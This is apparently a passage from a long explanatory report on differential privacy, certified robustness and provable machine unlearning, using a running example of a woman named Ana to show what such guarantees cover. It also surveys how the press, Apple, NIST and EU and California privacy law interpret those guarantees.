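The privacy unit and the perturbation set play the same part in their proofs, but mistakes in choosing them have different effects. If the privacy unit is too small, group privacy still gives a guarantee for two or three units together, though a weaker one. A robustness certificate gives no guarantee even just outside its radius.

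Too large a choice also causes different problems in privacy and in robustness. A larger privacy unit makes the model less accurate but doesn't expose anyone's secret, so a developer who is unsure can choose it and accept the lower accuracy. In certified robustness, a larger set can include inputs with a different correct answer, and the certificate then guarantees errors on them, so the developer has to avoid making the set too large as well as too small.

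On the other hand, it's easier to find out whether a perturbation set is reasonable. Tramèr and colleagues could show altered digits to forty people and ask what they saw. A developer can have people check random samples from a perturbation set. Nobody can draw a random sample of the texts that reveal Ana's illness without first knowing how to find them.

Certificates are also easier to check after training than DP guarantees. Anyone who can run a smoothed classifier can calculate the certified radius for an input, and the certification program abstains if the evidence is too weak. DP is a property of the training procedure, so Ana can't confirm it by querying the finished model. She has to rely on the developer's account of how the training program divided the text and how much noise it added.

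## What does provable unlearning promise to remove?

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Ginart, Guan and colleagues took up the problem in *Making AI Forget You* (2019) after one of them received an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and asked researchers to stop using their data. Deleting their records from a database is easy, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on the Biobank's data.

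Provable unlearning guarantees that the model after deletion is close to one trained without the forget set, which is the data someone has asked to delete. As with the privacy unit and the perturbation set, someone has to choose the forget set before anything can be proved.

### Exact unlearning

Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, F the forget set and U the deletion procedure. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data usually give different models. Ginart and colleagues therefore define deletion as successful if the updated model U(A(D), D, F) has exactly the same probability distribution as A(D∖F), a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

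Retraining from scratch always meets this standard, but it takes a lot of computation. Ginart and colleagues reduced the computation needed for k-means, which sorts data points into groups around k centres. Their version rounds each centre to the nearest point on a grid. A centre is an average of many data points, so removing one of them rarely changes the rounded value. The program checks whether the removal changes it, and retrains only if so. Across six datasets, this and a second method made deletion over 100 times faster on average.

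For neural networks, the best-known exact method is SISA. A developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) states that, for language models, using more shards reduces the resources needed for each deletion but increases those needed for training and for every answer, and that the combined model performs worse. The guarantee also covers only the shard with the deleted text. If another shard contains a copy, the model trained on that shard keeps what it learned from it.

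### The approximate guarantee beside DP

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the exact definition by borrowing the inequality from differential privacy. The two guarantees look like this, with S standing for any set of possible models:

- **Differential privacy:** P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ
- **Certified unlearning:** P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

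Both must also hold with the two sides swapped. DP compares two training runs on neighbouring datasets, and the developer does nothing afterwards. Certified unlearning compares a model that saw the forget set and then went through the deletion procedure with a model that never saw it.

A model trained with DP already satisfies the second inequality without any deletion procedure, at least for a small forget set. Google could therefore "unlearn" any single sequence from VaultGemma at ε = 2 without changing the model, if we compare it with a model trained on a blank in place of that sequence. The guarantee would weaken for several sequences, as in group privacy.

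In 2021, Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh defined deletion capacity as the number of examples a developer can delete before accuracy suffers, and showed that differentially private algorithms can achieve unlearning. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) worked out exactly how much deletion capacity such algorithms can provide.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can support perfect deletion without any privacy. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training data and gives each new item the label of the most similar stored one. Deleting an example from storage removes its influence completely, but until then anyone with access to the model can read it. Ginart and colleagues make the same point with a program that publishes its whole dataset. DP protects everyone in the data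 from the start, while unlearning protects people only after they ask.

### One Newton step and some noise

Guo and colleagues built their method for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights w that minimise the loss on the training data plus a penalty of strength λ for large weights. This total loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

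1. **Train with noise.** The program draws a random vector b, adds the term b·w to the loss, and finds the lowest point w.
2. **Measure the example's pull.** When someone requests a deletion, the program computes Δ, the deleted example's contribution to the gradient at w. It also computes the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining data curves.
3. **Move the weights.** The new weights are w + H⁻¹Δ. This is a Newton step, which jumps to the lowest point of a curve by treating it as a parabola.
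4. **Keep a running total.** The program adds up a limit on the error from each step. When the total exceeds a fixed budget, it retrains from scratch.

In least-squares regression the loss is a parabola, so the step lands exactly on the lowest point. In logistic regression the step lands slightly off that point, leaving a small gradient u that could reveal something about the deleted example. The paper describes a case where even a tiny trace can matter. A weight is zero unless a particular example was in the data, so an update that shrinks the weight to almost zero still reveals that the example was there.

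The noise from the first step hides this trace. Weights with a leftover gradient u under the noise b exactly minimize the loss under the slightly different noise b − u. An observer who doesn't know b can hardly tell these two cases apart if u is small compared with the noise.

The proof needs a limit on the length of u. If no example's gradient is longer than C, and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change, then with n training examples the length of u is at most

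4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = ¼. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, each deletion leaves an error of at most about 0.01. If the noise has standard deviation 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the error budget is about 0.23, so the program can delete 22 examples before it has to retrain.

That is the worst case, but a limit calculated from the actual data allows far more deletions. On a million photographs of scenes, the classifier supported over 10,000 deletions at ε = 1, though its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual examples used up more of the budget. Among handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove because the model had relied on them most.

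Guo and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews. The language model RoBERTa turned each review into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier used those numbers to judge whether the review was positive. Deleting a review took 0.07 seconds, compared with about a minute for retraining. The certificate covers only the linear classifier, so it guarantees nothing about the text RoBERTa was trained on.

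### Why this doesn't work for a whole language model

A language model's loss has many low points, unlike a bowl, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting values and the order of the data. Without the forget set, training might have reached a quite different point, and one small step from the current model is not guaranteed to reach it. Guo and colleagues list such losses as unsupported. No one has useful values of C and γ for a large network either. The Hessian is also an obstacle because it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

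Researchers have since replaced some of these assumptions with clipping and noise, much as DP-SGD does. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) clips either the model or its gradients to limit how much the models with and without the forget set can differ, then adds noise during further training to hide the difference. The method doesn't require a convex loss. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls non-convexity a key barrier, and *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) describes assumptions about the regularity of the loss as standard.

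Some of these guarantees also use a different point of comparison. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. A procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy this definition perfectly, because it would make both models equally useless. The certificate therefore has to come with a separate measurement of accuracy.

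### What do certificates for language models cover?

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) achieved exact deletion in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters by recording training and replaying it. The program logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves copies of the model as it trains. To delete some examples, it returns to the last copy saved before any of them were used and repeats the rest of the training, replacing each deleted example with dummy text that has no effect.

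After a random 5% of the examples had been deleted in this way, every parameter of the Pythia 2.8B model was bit-for-bit identical to its counterpart from a separate run with the same blanks. The method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of 4,000 examples removed. The method certifies that the model is exactly what the recorded run would have produced with the deleted examples blanked out. The experiments started from existing models, so the certificate does not cover the text those models were trained on before logging began.

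X also tried moving the remaining examples up to fill the gaps. On a smaller model, this gave different parameters in all four tests. "The model trained without this data" can therefore mean several models, and a developer who promises an exact match has to specify which one.

Exact replay can be slow. If someone's 100 posts are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears on average 1% of the way through the run, so the program has to repeat the other 99%.

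Other exact methods avoid this by keeping private data out of the main model. According to X's survey of earlier work, S3T trains separate add-on components on separate parts of the data, and LMEraser does something similar with learned prompts. Muresanu and colleagues adapt a model by putting examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Each method can exactly delete the data used to adapt the model, but doesn't remove what the main model learned in pretraining.

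### Three posts and ten articles

Suppose Ana later writes three posts about her lymphoma on a public forum. She also raises money for her hospital, and ten articles by other people mention her illness. A developer trains a language model on all 13 texts. Ana then asks the developer to delete her data. The developer finds the three posts under her account name, makes them the forget set, and retrains the model from scratch.

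Retraining without the three posts is exact unlearning, but the new model was still trained on ten articles that state the diagnosis. If the original model output her correct diagnosis 92% of the time and the retrained one does so 90% of the time, deleting the posts lowers the rate by only the two percentage points they were responsible for.

An approximate guarantee would not help Ana either. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model has to behave almost like the retrained one, so it must name her illness between 89% and 91% of the time. A model that always refused to answer would protect her better but violate the guarantee. The digit classifiers had a similar problem, since their certificates required them to keep giving an answer that had become wrong.

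In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. The established goal is to reverse the effect of training on particular examples, which they call "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned from the data about a concept or behaviour. The target of unlearning is then a model trained without any example of the concept, even if the removal request includes only a few.

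In Ana's case, untraining removes the three posts, while unlearning in this sense would remove the effect of all 13 texts. If the forget set already contains every relevant text, the two goals are the same. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not be able to specify the full set. Secret-level DP has the same problem.

### Text that survives its own deletion

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested retraining directly. They trained models of about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

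The researchers removed these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies, while the strongest deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

| What the filter removed | Share of training text removed | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 0.05% | up to about 40% |
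| Passages sharing any 5 consecutive tokens | 31% | about 1% |

Near-duplicates explain most of the 40%. Liu and colleagues searched for texts similar to a random selection of these sequences and found some for every sequence. With the strongest filter, the remaining sequences were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that a model had creatively reconstructed a missing text.

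Many of the surviving sequences were templates, such as a genealogy site's standard sentence about the history of a surname. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and also found that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate. Private messages usually have few near-copies, so the 40% does not apply to messages like Ana's. But the test counted only exact wording, and the ten articles about Ana may share no sentences with her posts.

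In a second experiment, the researchers made a model reproduce a text that was never in its training data. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, and trained existing models on those versions. One test replaced half of each text's tokens with random ones, so no long run of the original survived in any version. A model with only 500 million parameters still learned to complete the original word for word. A developer who searched the training data for the original text would have found nothing to put in the forget set.

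### Removing data and suppressing answers

Retraining without the data is often called the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, put the phrase in quotation marks because even perfect retraining may not achieve what people want from it. They distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model, from *suppression*, which makes unwanted answers less likely. They identify five mismatches between these methods and the goals people have for them:

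1. Suppressing an answer doesn't remove the data behind it, which may still affect the model in other ways.
2. Removing data doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar content.
3. A model isn't the same as its outputs. A user can put facts about someone into a prompt, and the model may combine them with what it learned from similar people to infer that person's health.
4. Controlling outputs doesn't control what people do with them.
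5. Both methods can damage knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

The image generator CommonCanvas is an example of the second mismatch. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so the data contained no unlicensed official pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because the data included photographs of him that people had taken at places such as Disney World and shared. These photographs correspond to the ten articles about Ana.

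A wider forget set leaves less of a person's information behind, but it also removes other people's data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether someone's request that a company delete images of them should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. The developer has to decide this before retraining, so the "gold standard" also depends on that choice.

Ana could ask for any of three things:

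| Goal | What the developer does | How the diagnosis could still come out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove her posts | Retrains without three texts | The model learned it from the ten articles |
| Remove the fact | Retrains without all 13 texts | The developer missed a text, or the model infers it from hints |
| Suppress the answer | Blocks replies that mention her illness | Someone finds a question that gets past the filter |

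Suppression comes closest to what Ana probably wants, but it comes without a proof. It also requires the developer to keep the information she wanted deleted, because a filter can't block her diagnosis without some record of what it is. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can help with some goals but is not a general solution.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is evidence of the second mismatch, though several people worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. Later papers have mostly built on the distinction rather than disputed it. Triantafillou, who worked on both *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and the proposal for "untraining", in effect adds a goal between the two, which is to remove a whole concept from the model and not only from its answers. Yoon and colleagues (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data and use other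 names for suppression and editing.

### Unlearning without a proof

Most unlearning methods for large language models belong to the suppression group. A common one, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Researchers then question the model to check whether it has stopped answering. These tests can show that a method works on the questions asked, but not that the model resembles a retrained one. In Ana's case, a model that could no longer name her illness would be *less* like the retrained model.

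In provable unlearning, the forget set is a list of actual training examples, but in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) it consists of textbook-style passages that another language model wrote to represent a subject. Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they have to guess what it contains. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines two resulting errors, in which an unlearning request leaves out text that the model has memorised or includes text that it hasn't.

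Unlearning methods can seem more effective than they are. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that further training, even on harmless and unrelated text, can quickly bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that common membership inference tests overstate the privacy these methods provide, because they apply one attack to all examples instead of adapting it to each.

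Some researchers now aim for more than Ana originally requested. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes "deep unlearning", which requires that a fact can't be inferred from what the model retains. A model that lost "lymphoma" but retained the fact that Ana had chemotherapy at a blood cancer clinic would not meet this requirement. Deep unlearning is closer to what she wants than any certificate is, but researchers can only test it with the inferences they think of.

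### Can Ana check that the developer deleted her posts?

Even if Ana wanted only her three posts removed, no one could prove from the finished model that this had happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can lead to the same parameters. The paper compares training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants hers back, the builder can give her the other friend's unused block and leave the castle alone.

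A dishonest developer can do something similar with training data, which Thudi and colleagues call forging:

1. Find every training step that used the deleted example.
2. For each one, search the remaining data for a different batch that gives almost the same average gradient.
3. Write the new batches into the training log in place of the old ones.

The log now describes a run that never used the example but ends with the same model. An inspector who repeats the steps has to allow small discrepancies because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and the discrepancies caused by the forged batches can be just as small. The developer can therefore leave every parameter unchanged and still claim to have deleted the data.

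Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, as privacy is in DP, and they call definitions based on similar parameters incorrect. This is a strong objection to methods that only measure the distance between two finished models. It is a weaker objection to certified unlearning, which they accept gives rigorous guarantees, provided someone also verifies that the developer ran the certified algorithm. Forging shows that Ana needs an audit of the process, because neither the model nor an ordinary training log is enough, but it does not show that honest deletion fails.

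Different datasets can produce the same model, which also limits what an honest developer can do. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, studied deletion procedures that receive only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a "model" that stores only the largest number in its data stores 5 for both {5, 3} and {5, 1}. After someone deletes the 5, the model should store 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a procedure that sees only the stored 5 and the request to delete 5 can't tell which. Radić and colleagues proved that to handle any such request, a model must retain extra information about its training data, possibly more than ordinary training would keep.

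Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) instead propose a weaker guarantee in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*. The usual definition protects against an attacker who may know all the remaining data. They consider this unrealistic, so their definition protects only against an attacker who can see what the system has stored. A system that learns from fewer examples then has less to protect and less to update, and they give an exact deletion algorithm of this kind for linear classifiers. For Ana, the assumption about the attacker matters less than the ten articles, which anyone can read without breaking into the system.

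## How do regulators, companies and journalists read these guarantees?

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but news articles about the model have presented it as protecting a person, a fact or a whole document. That is one of four common ways to misread a formal guarantee:

- putting a person, document or fact in place of the stated unit
- comparing values of ε that apply to different units
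- treating a guarantee for one stage of training as a guarantee for the whole system
- treating a proof as evidence that a product complies with the law

The documented cases come mainly from marketing and the press, and occasionally from research papers. Regulators and standards bodies have been more careful.

### What did people write about VaultGemma?

Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* describes differential privacy as limiting what a model can reveal about "any one person". For VaultGemma, this is accurate only if everything about that person is in a single sequence. The article reports Google's claim that developers can safely train the model on sensitive data, but the guarantee covers only pretraining, not sensitive data that a developer adds later. The article adds that organisations would need proper controls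 and that VaultGemma isn't meant for production use.

The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* treats a guarantee about sequences as if it covered whole documents. It says that, in theory, nobody could reconstruct confidential documents from VaultGemma even if Google had trained it on them. But a 5,000-word contract would span at least seven sequences, for which the group privacy formula gives an ε of at least 14. The guarantee therefore doesn't prove the claim, though the claim may well be true in practice for a contract that occurs only once, since reproducing thousands of words is very hard.

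*Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opens with private facts that may appear only once, such as a phone number, and calls VaultGemma the first open model that is "guaranteed not to remember such facts". It later correctly gives the unit of protection as a 1,024-token sequence and warns that the model can learn information that appears repeatedly. Someone who read only the headline would think that the model redacts personal information, but DP-SGD doesn't remove any text from the training data.

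The introduction to Google's own technical report also changes the unit, as journalists did, by referring to a document or a user's data rather than a sequence. Google DeepMind's product page states the sequence-level guarantee with the correct ε and δ, but under the heading "Helps ensure privacy compliance". That claim is vague enough to be defensible, because European regulators do consider DP when they assess a model. But the page names no law, and no privacy law uses a 1,024-token sequence as its unit.

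The same page says that VaultGemma's small size makes it efficient to train custom models that are "private by design". This extends a guarantee about pretraining to models that other developers will make. Noor and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave the data used for it open to extraction. A custom model is private in the formal sense only if its developer also uses DP for the new data.

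### Comparing values of ε

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, maintains *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. These examples from the list are in order of ε, which would also be their order of strength if they all had the same unit and δ:

| Data release | ε | Privacy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data on US broadband coverage | 0.2 | One user |
| Google's data on travel within cities | 0.66 | Whether one user travelled from one particular area to another in one week |
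| Wikipedia page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user's views in one day |
| Google searches about symptoms | 1.68 | One user's searches in one day |
| Google's Environmental Insights Explorer | 2 | One user's data for one week |
| Israel's data on births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |

The original paper on Google's travel data didn't state the unit of protection. According to Desfontaines, this could have led readers to think that ε = 0.66 covered everything about a user. Other researchers pointed out the problem, and the paper's authors published a clarification. Someone who commutes between two of these areas every week for a year makes 104 protected trips (52 in each direction), which together have an ε of about 69.

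Even a single organisation can use the same ε for different guarantees. Wikipedia's statistics for July 2015 to early February 2017 have ε = 1 for 300 page views per day, while those for the next six years have ε = 1 for only 30. For a reader who opened 300 pages in one day, ε is therefore 1 in the older data and 10 in the newer data.

The 2020 US census had an ε of about 19.6, which Dreben, who has blogged about DP disclosures, says critics widely considered too weak. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is almost ten times smaller, but the two aren't directly comparable because VaultGemma's applies to one sequence of text and the census's applies to a person. Someone whose writing fills ten of VaultGemma's sequences has an ε of 20. The census also uses the replace-one relation, which makes its ε larger than an add-or-remove relation would.

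A proposed privacy label, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, could encourage such comparisons. Its sample lists the unit of protection as one user's data for one day, but it also calls ε = 2 a moderate balance and values above 20 "non-ideal". Those ratings would mean something quite different if the unit were a single transaction or a person's whole history. The sample gives ρ, the parameter of zCDP, as 3.85. With the label's δ of 10⁻⁷, the usual conversion would give an ε of nearly 20, so even a reader who noticed the unit could be misled by reading 3.85 as ε.

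### Apple's daily budget

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use local DP to collect some data from its customers' devices, but it didn't publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the settings by decompiling parts of the software, changing its configuration files and examining the reports it prepared for Apple (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

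Each item had a fairly small budget. The software scrambled an emoji with ε = 1 and a previously unseen word with ε = 2, and a limit in the code prevented larger values. However, a device could send several items a day, and the budget grew again every day. For the four features Apple had announced, the settings allowed a total ε of 16 per day:

| Feature | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
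|---|---|---|---|
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The link feature didn't seem to work on Macs yet, so their actual limit was 6 per day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word a day, the limit was 14 per day.

Unused budget carried over. In one of the paper's examples, someone types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages on the same day. The software sends ten to Apple that day and the other ten the next. The budget also had no lifetime limit, so a year's use could add up to an ε of 2,190 on a Mac or 5,110 on an iPhone. The small ε for one emoji was therefore a poor measure of the protection for someone who used emoji every day.

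These totals assume that an observer can tell which reports came from the same device. Apple said it attached no user or device identifiers, and Tang and colleagues left the effect of this to future work. Desfontaines thinks that accounting for it would give a stronger guarantee, so the yearly totals probably overstate the risk. But local DP alone guaranteed nothing stronger, and Apple's customers could not learn the totals without reverse-engineering the software.

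In 2017, a 9to5Mac report on the study also left out part of the unit, giving macOS an epsilon of 6 and iOS 10 an epsilon of 14 without saying that these were daily limits. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, did specify the period in the same article, calling 14 per day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard.

Apple has since published its settings. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives a value of ε and a daily limit on contributions for several features. Desfontaines combined Apple's published figures into daily totals, which can be set beside the 2017 findings:

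| Feature | macOS in 2017, ε per day | Apple's published settings, ε per day |
|---|---|---|
| New words | 4 | 16 |
| Emoji | 1 | 4 |
| Search hints | 1 | 8 |

The total for these three features rose from 6 to 28. Apple became more open about its budgets but also made them larger, and it still sets them per day.

Apple's newer descriptions are less specific. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple learns which prompts people use to create custom emoji. Apple checks whether a particular phrase has appeared on a device, and the device sometimes returns a random answer. Apple promises a "mathematical guarantee that unique or rare prompts aren't discovered" and says that hundreds of people must use a term before it can discover it. This is easier to understand than ε and closer to what a user probably cares about. But the post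 gives neither ε nor the privacy unit, so a reader can't check what the guarantee covers or whether it still renews daily.

Apple uses a similar method for email. It sends devices embeddings of synthetic messages, each device finds the one closest to a sample of its recent emails, and Apple learns which ones devices choose most often. The emails stay on the device. Even so, someone whose device takes part for a year needs to know whether the privacy budget covers one answer, one day or the whole year.

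### Does NIST read the unit more carefully?

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, treats the choice of unit as a central part of any DP guarantee. In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais write that the unit is "in many ways" more important to real-world privacy than ε.

The main example is a café that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose someone who knows about all the other sales wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200. Event-level DP protects single transactions, so it makes it hard to tell whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611. But fewer than 30 and more than 200 differ by at least 172 transactions, and even with a strict ε of 0.1 per transaction, the group guarantee for 172 transactions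 has an ε of 17.2. User-level DP covers any number of purchases by the same customer.

Near and Darais suggest checking whether a unit is suitable by describing two situations that an attacker shouldn't be able to tell apart, writing down the dataset for each, and asking whether the datasets are neighbours. If they aren't, the guarantee doesn't directly cover the harm of an attacker telling those situations apart. For Ana's posts and the articles about her, one dataset would contain 13 texts that mention her lymphoma and the other would contain none. These datasets aren't neighbours under sequence-level, document-level or user-level DP.

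The draft also explains the weakness in Apple's method, which is that a daily limit on contributions protects what someone does on a single day but not a habit that continues for weeks. Similarly, event-level DP for taxi data can hide one trip without hiding where a passenger lives. Near and Darais recommend user-level DP, or a limit on each person's total contributions, as the safest default. They also warn that guarantees with different units aren't directly comparable, even when ε and δ are the same.

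NIST revised its draft guidelines partly in response to comments, and Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist who worked on them, said the changes made the language more precise. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the company Captain Compliance, the guidelines recommend user-level privacy and describe event-level privacy as potentially "surprisingly weak". NIST's announcement says buyers should examine claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

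### Who contributed the data?

Even NIST's careful draft drew objections. It promises that an outcome will be about the same "whether or not you contribute your data". World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy policy research group, replied in its comments to NIST that people hardly ever contribute their data to anyone. Tens of thousands of organisations may hold information about a person that they collected, bought or exchanged, often without the person's knowledge.

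The DP inequality doesn't depend on consent, so a guarantee for scraped text is as valid as one for volunteered text. The objection is to the wording, which suggests that people have a choice, although Ana has none about Tom's messages or the articles about her.

World Privacy Forum also argued that, as a matter of policy, "privacy does not come in units". It accepted NIST's technical use of "unit of privacy", but worried that lawmakers might copy the phrase into legislation without its technical meaning. It asked NIST to recognise the privacy of households and communities as well, citing the rules that Māori and First Nations groups have developed for data about them. A developer could use a larger unit to cover a household whose members it can identify, but this would not determine who may speak for a community.

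The draft suggested that certification could assure people who don't understand the mathematics. The World Privacy Forum doubted that anyone could guarantee privacy when so many people and systems handle the data. It preferred contracts and laws that make organisations accountable and give people a remedy when something goes wrong. A certificate can show that a developer applied clipping and noise correctly, but it gives Ana no remedy if the chosen privacy unit failed to protect her.

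### What do privacy and AI laws protect?

Laws describe what they protect in terms of people, information and risks. None of the following rules has a unit that matches a formal guarantee exactly:

| Rule | What it protects | Closest formal guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU test for an anonymous model | Personal data about people in the training data | User-level DP | Texts by other people, and no set value of ε |
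| EU right to erasure | Personal data concerning the person who asks | Provable unlearning | Someone has to find all the relevant data |
| California's right to deletion | Personal information a business collected from the consumer | Provable unlearning of that information | Information from other people |
| EU AI Act's robustness duty | The performance of a high-risk AI system | Certified robustness | No stated perturbation set |

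### When is a model anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous has far fewer obligations for that model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, states in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data went into it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident (EDPB, 2024). Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

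DP can help a developer meet this test, but the EDPB doesn't treat a proof as compliance. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* lists DP among several things for regulators to consider, along with tests against current extraction attacks and records of how the developer chose and prepared the data. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the developer has to supply the evidence.

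How a regulator reads VaultGemma's guarantee could depend on how many sequences contain the data. If one sequence contains the nine-digit account number from the earlier example, the limit is about 1 in 130 million, which a regulator could reasonably call insignificant. If seven sequences contain it, the limit is 1 in 820, which is much harder to dismiss. The EDPB's test concerns the account holder's data, however many sequences contain it. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the developer could still use extraction tests to argue that the real likelihood is lower.

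The meaning of "personal data" is disputed. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks, had sent a consultancy people's written comments, labelled with codes instead of names. According to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026), the ruling means that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

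In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines that take up this approach. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would replace an opinion from 2014. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that anonymity now depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the draft adds re-identification by inference to what an organisation must consider. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

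The European Commission has also proposed writing the court's approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Civil society groups objected to the ruling and then to the proposal. The commentary *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026) calls their response "politically understandable, but legally poor". It warns that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under more complicated arrangements.

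An approach to identifiability that depends on who holds the information differs from every DP neighbour relation, because those don't depend on who sees the output. Suppose a model's reply says that a friend of Tom's missed a wedding because of lymphoma. A stranger couldn't tell that the friend is Ana, but Tom's sister could. If a company keeps the model for its own staff, it may be able to argue that nobody there could identify her. That argument is probably weaker for a model like VaultGemma, which anyone can download, including people who know her.

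### Erasure and deletion

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. The right also covers personal data in text that other people wrote. In its 2017 *Nowak* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the ten articles about Ana's illness contain her personal data.

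The right also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. The legally required forget set could therefore be larger than Ana's three posts but smaller than all 13 texts. With exact unlearning, a developer can prove that it removed a given set, but a lawyer or regulator may first have to decide what belongs in it. Article 17 also doesn't specify how to erase information from a trained model, or whether an approximate guarantee with some value of ε would be enough.

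The California Consumer Privacy Act has a narrower rule, which lets people ask a business to delete personal information that it collected *from* them. This is closer to the forget set a developer could build from an account name, and it would generally leave out what Tom wrote. The act also excludes much of the information people have made public, so even Ana's posts on an open forum might not qualify.

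California's law is broad in other ways. Its definition of personal information includes information that someone could reasonably link to a household, and since 2025 the act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A separate law, the Delete Act, lets people send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, who had to begin processing these requests in August 2026. These requests also cover information that brokers obtained from others. Ana's rights in California could depend on whether her data is held by a chatbot company she uses or a broker she has never heard of.

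### The AI Act's robustness duty

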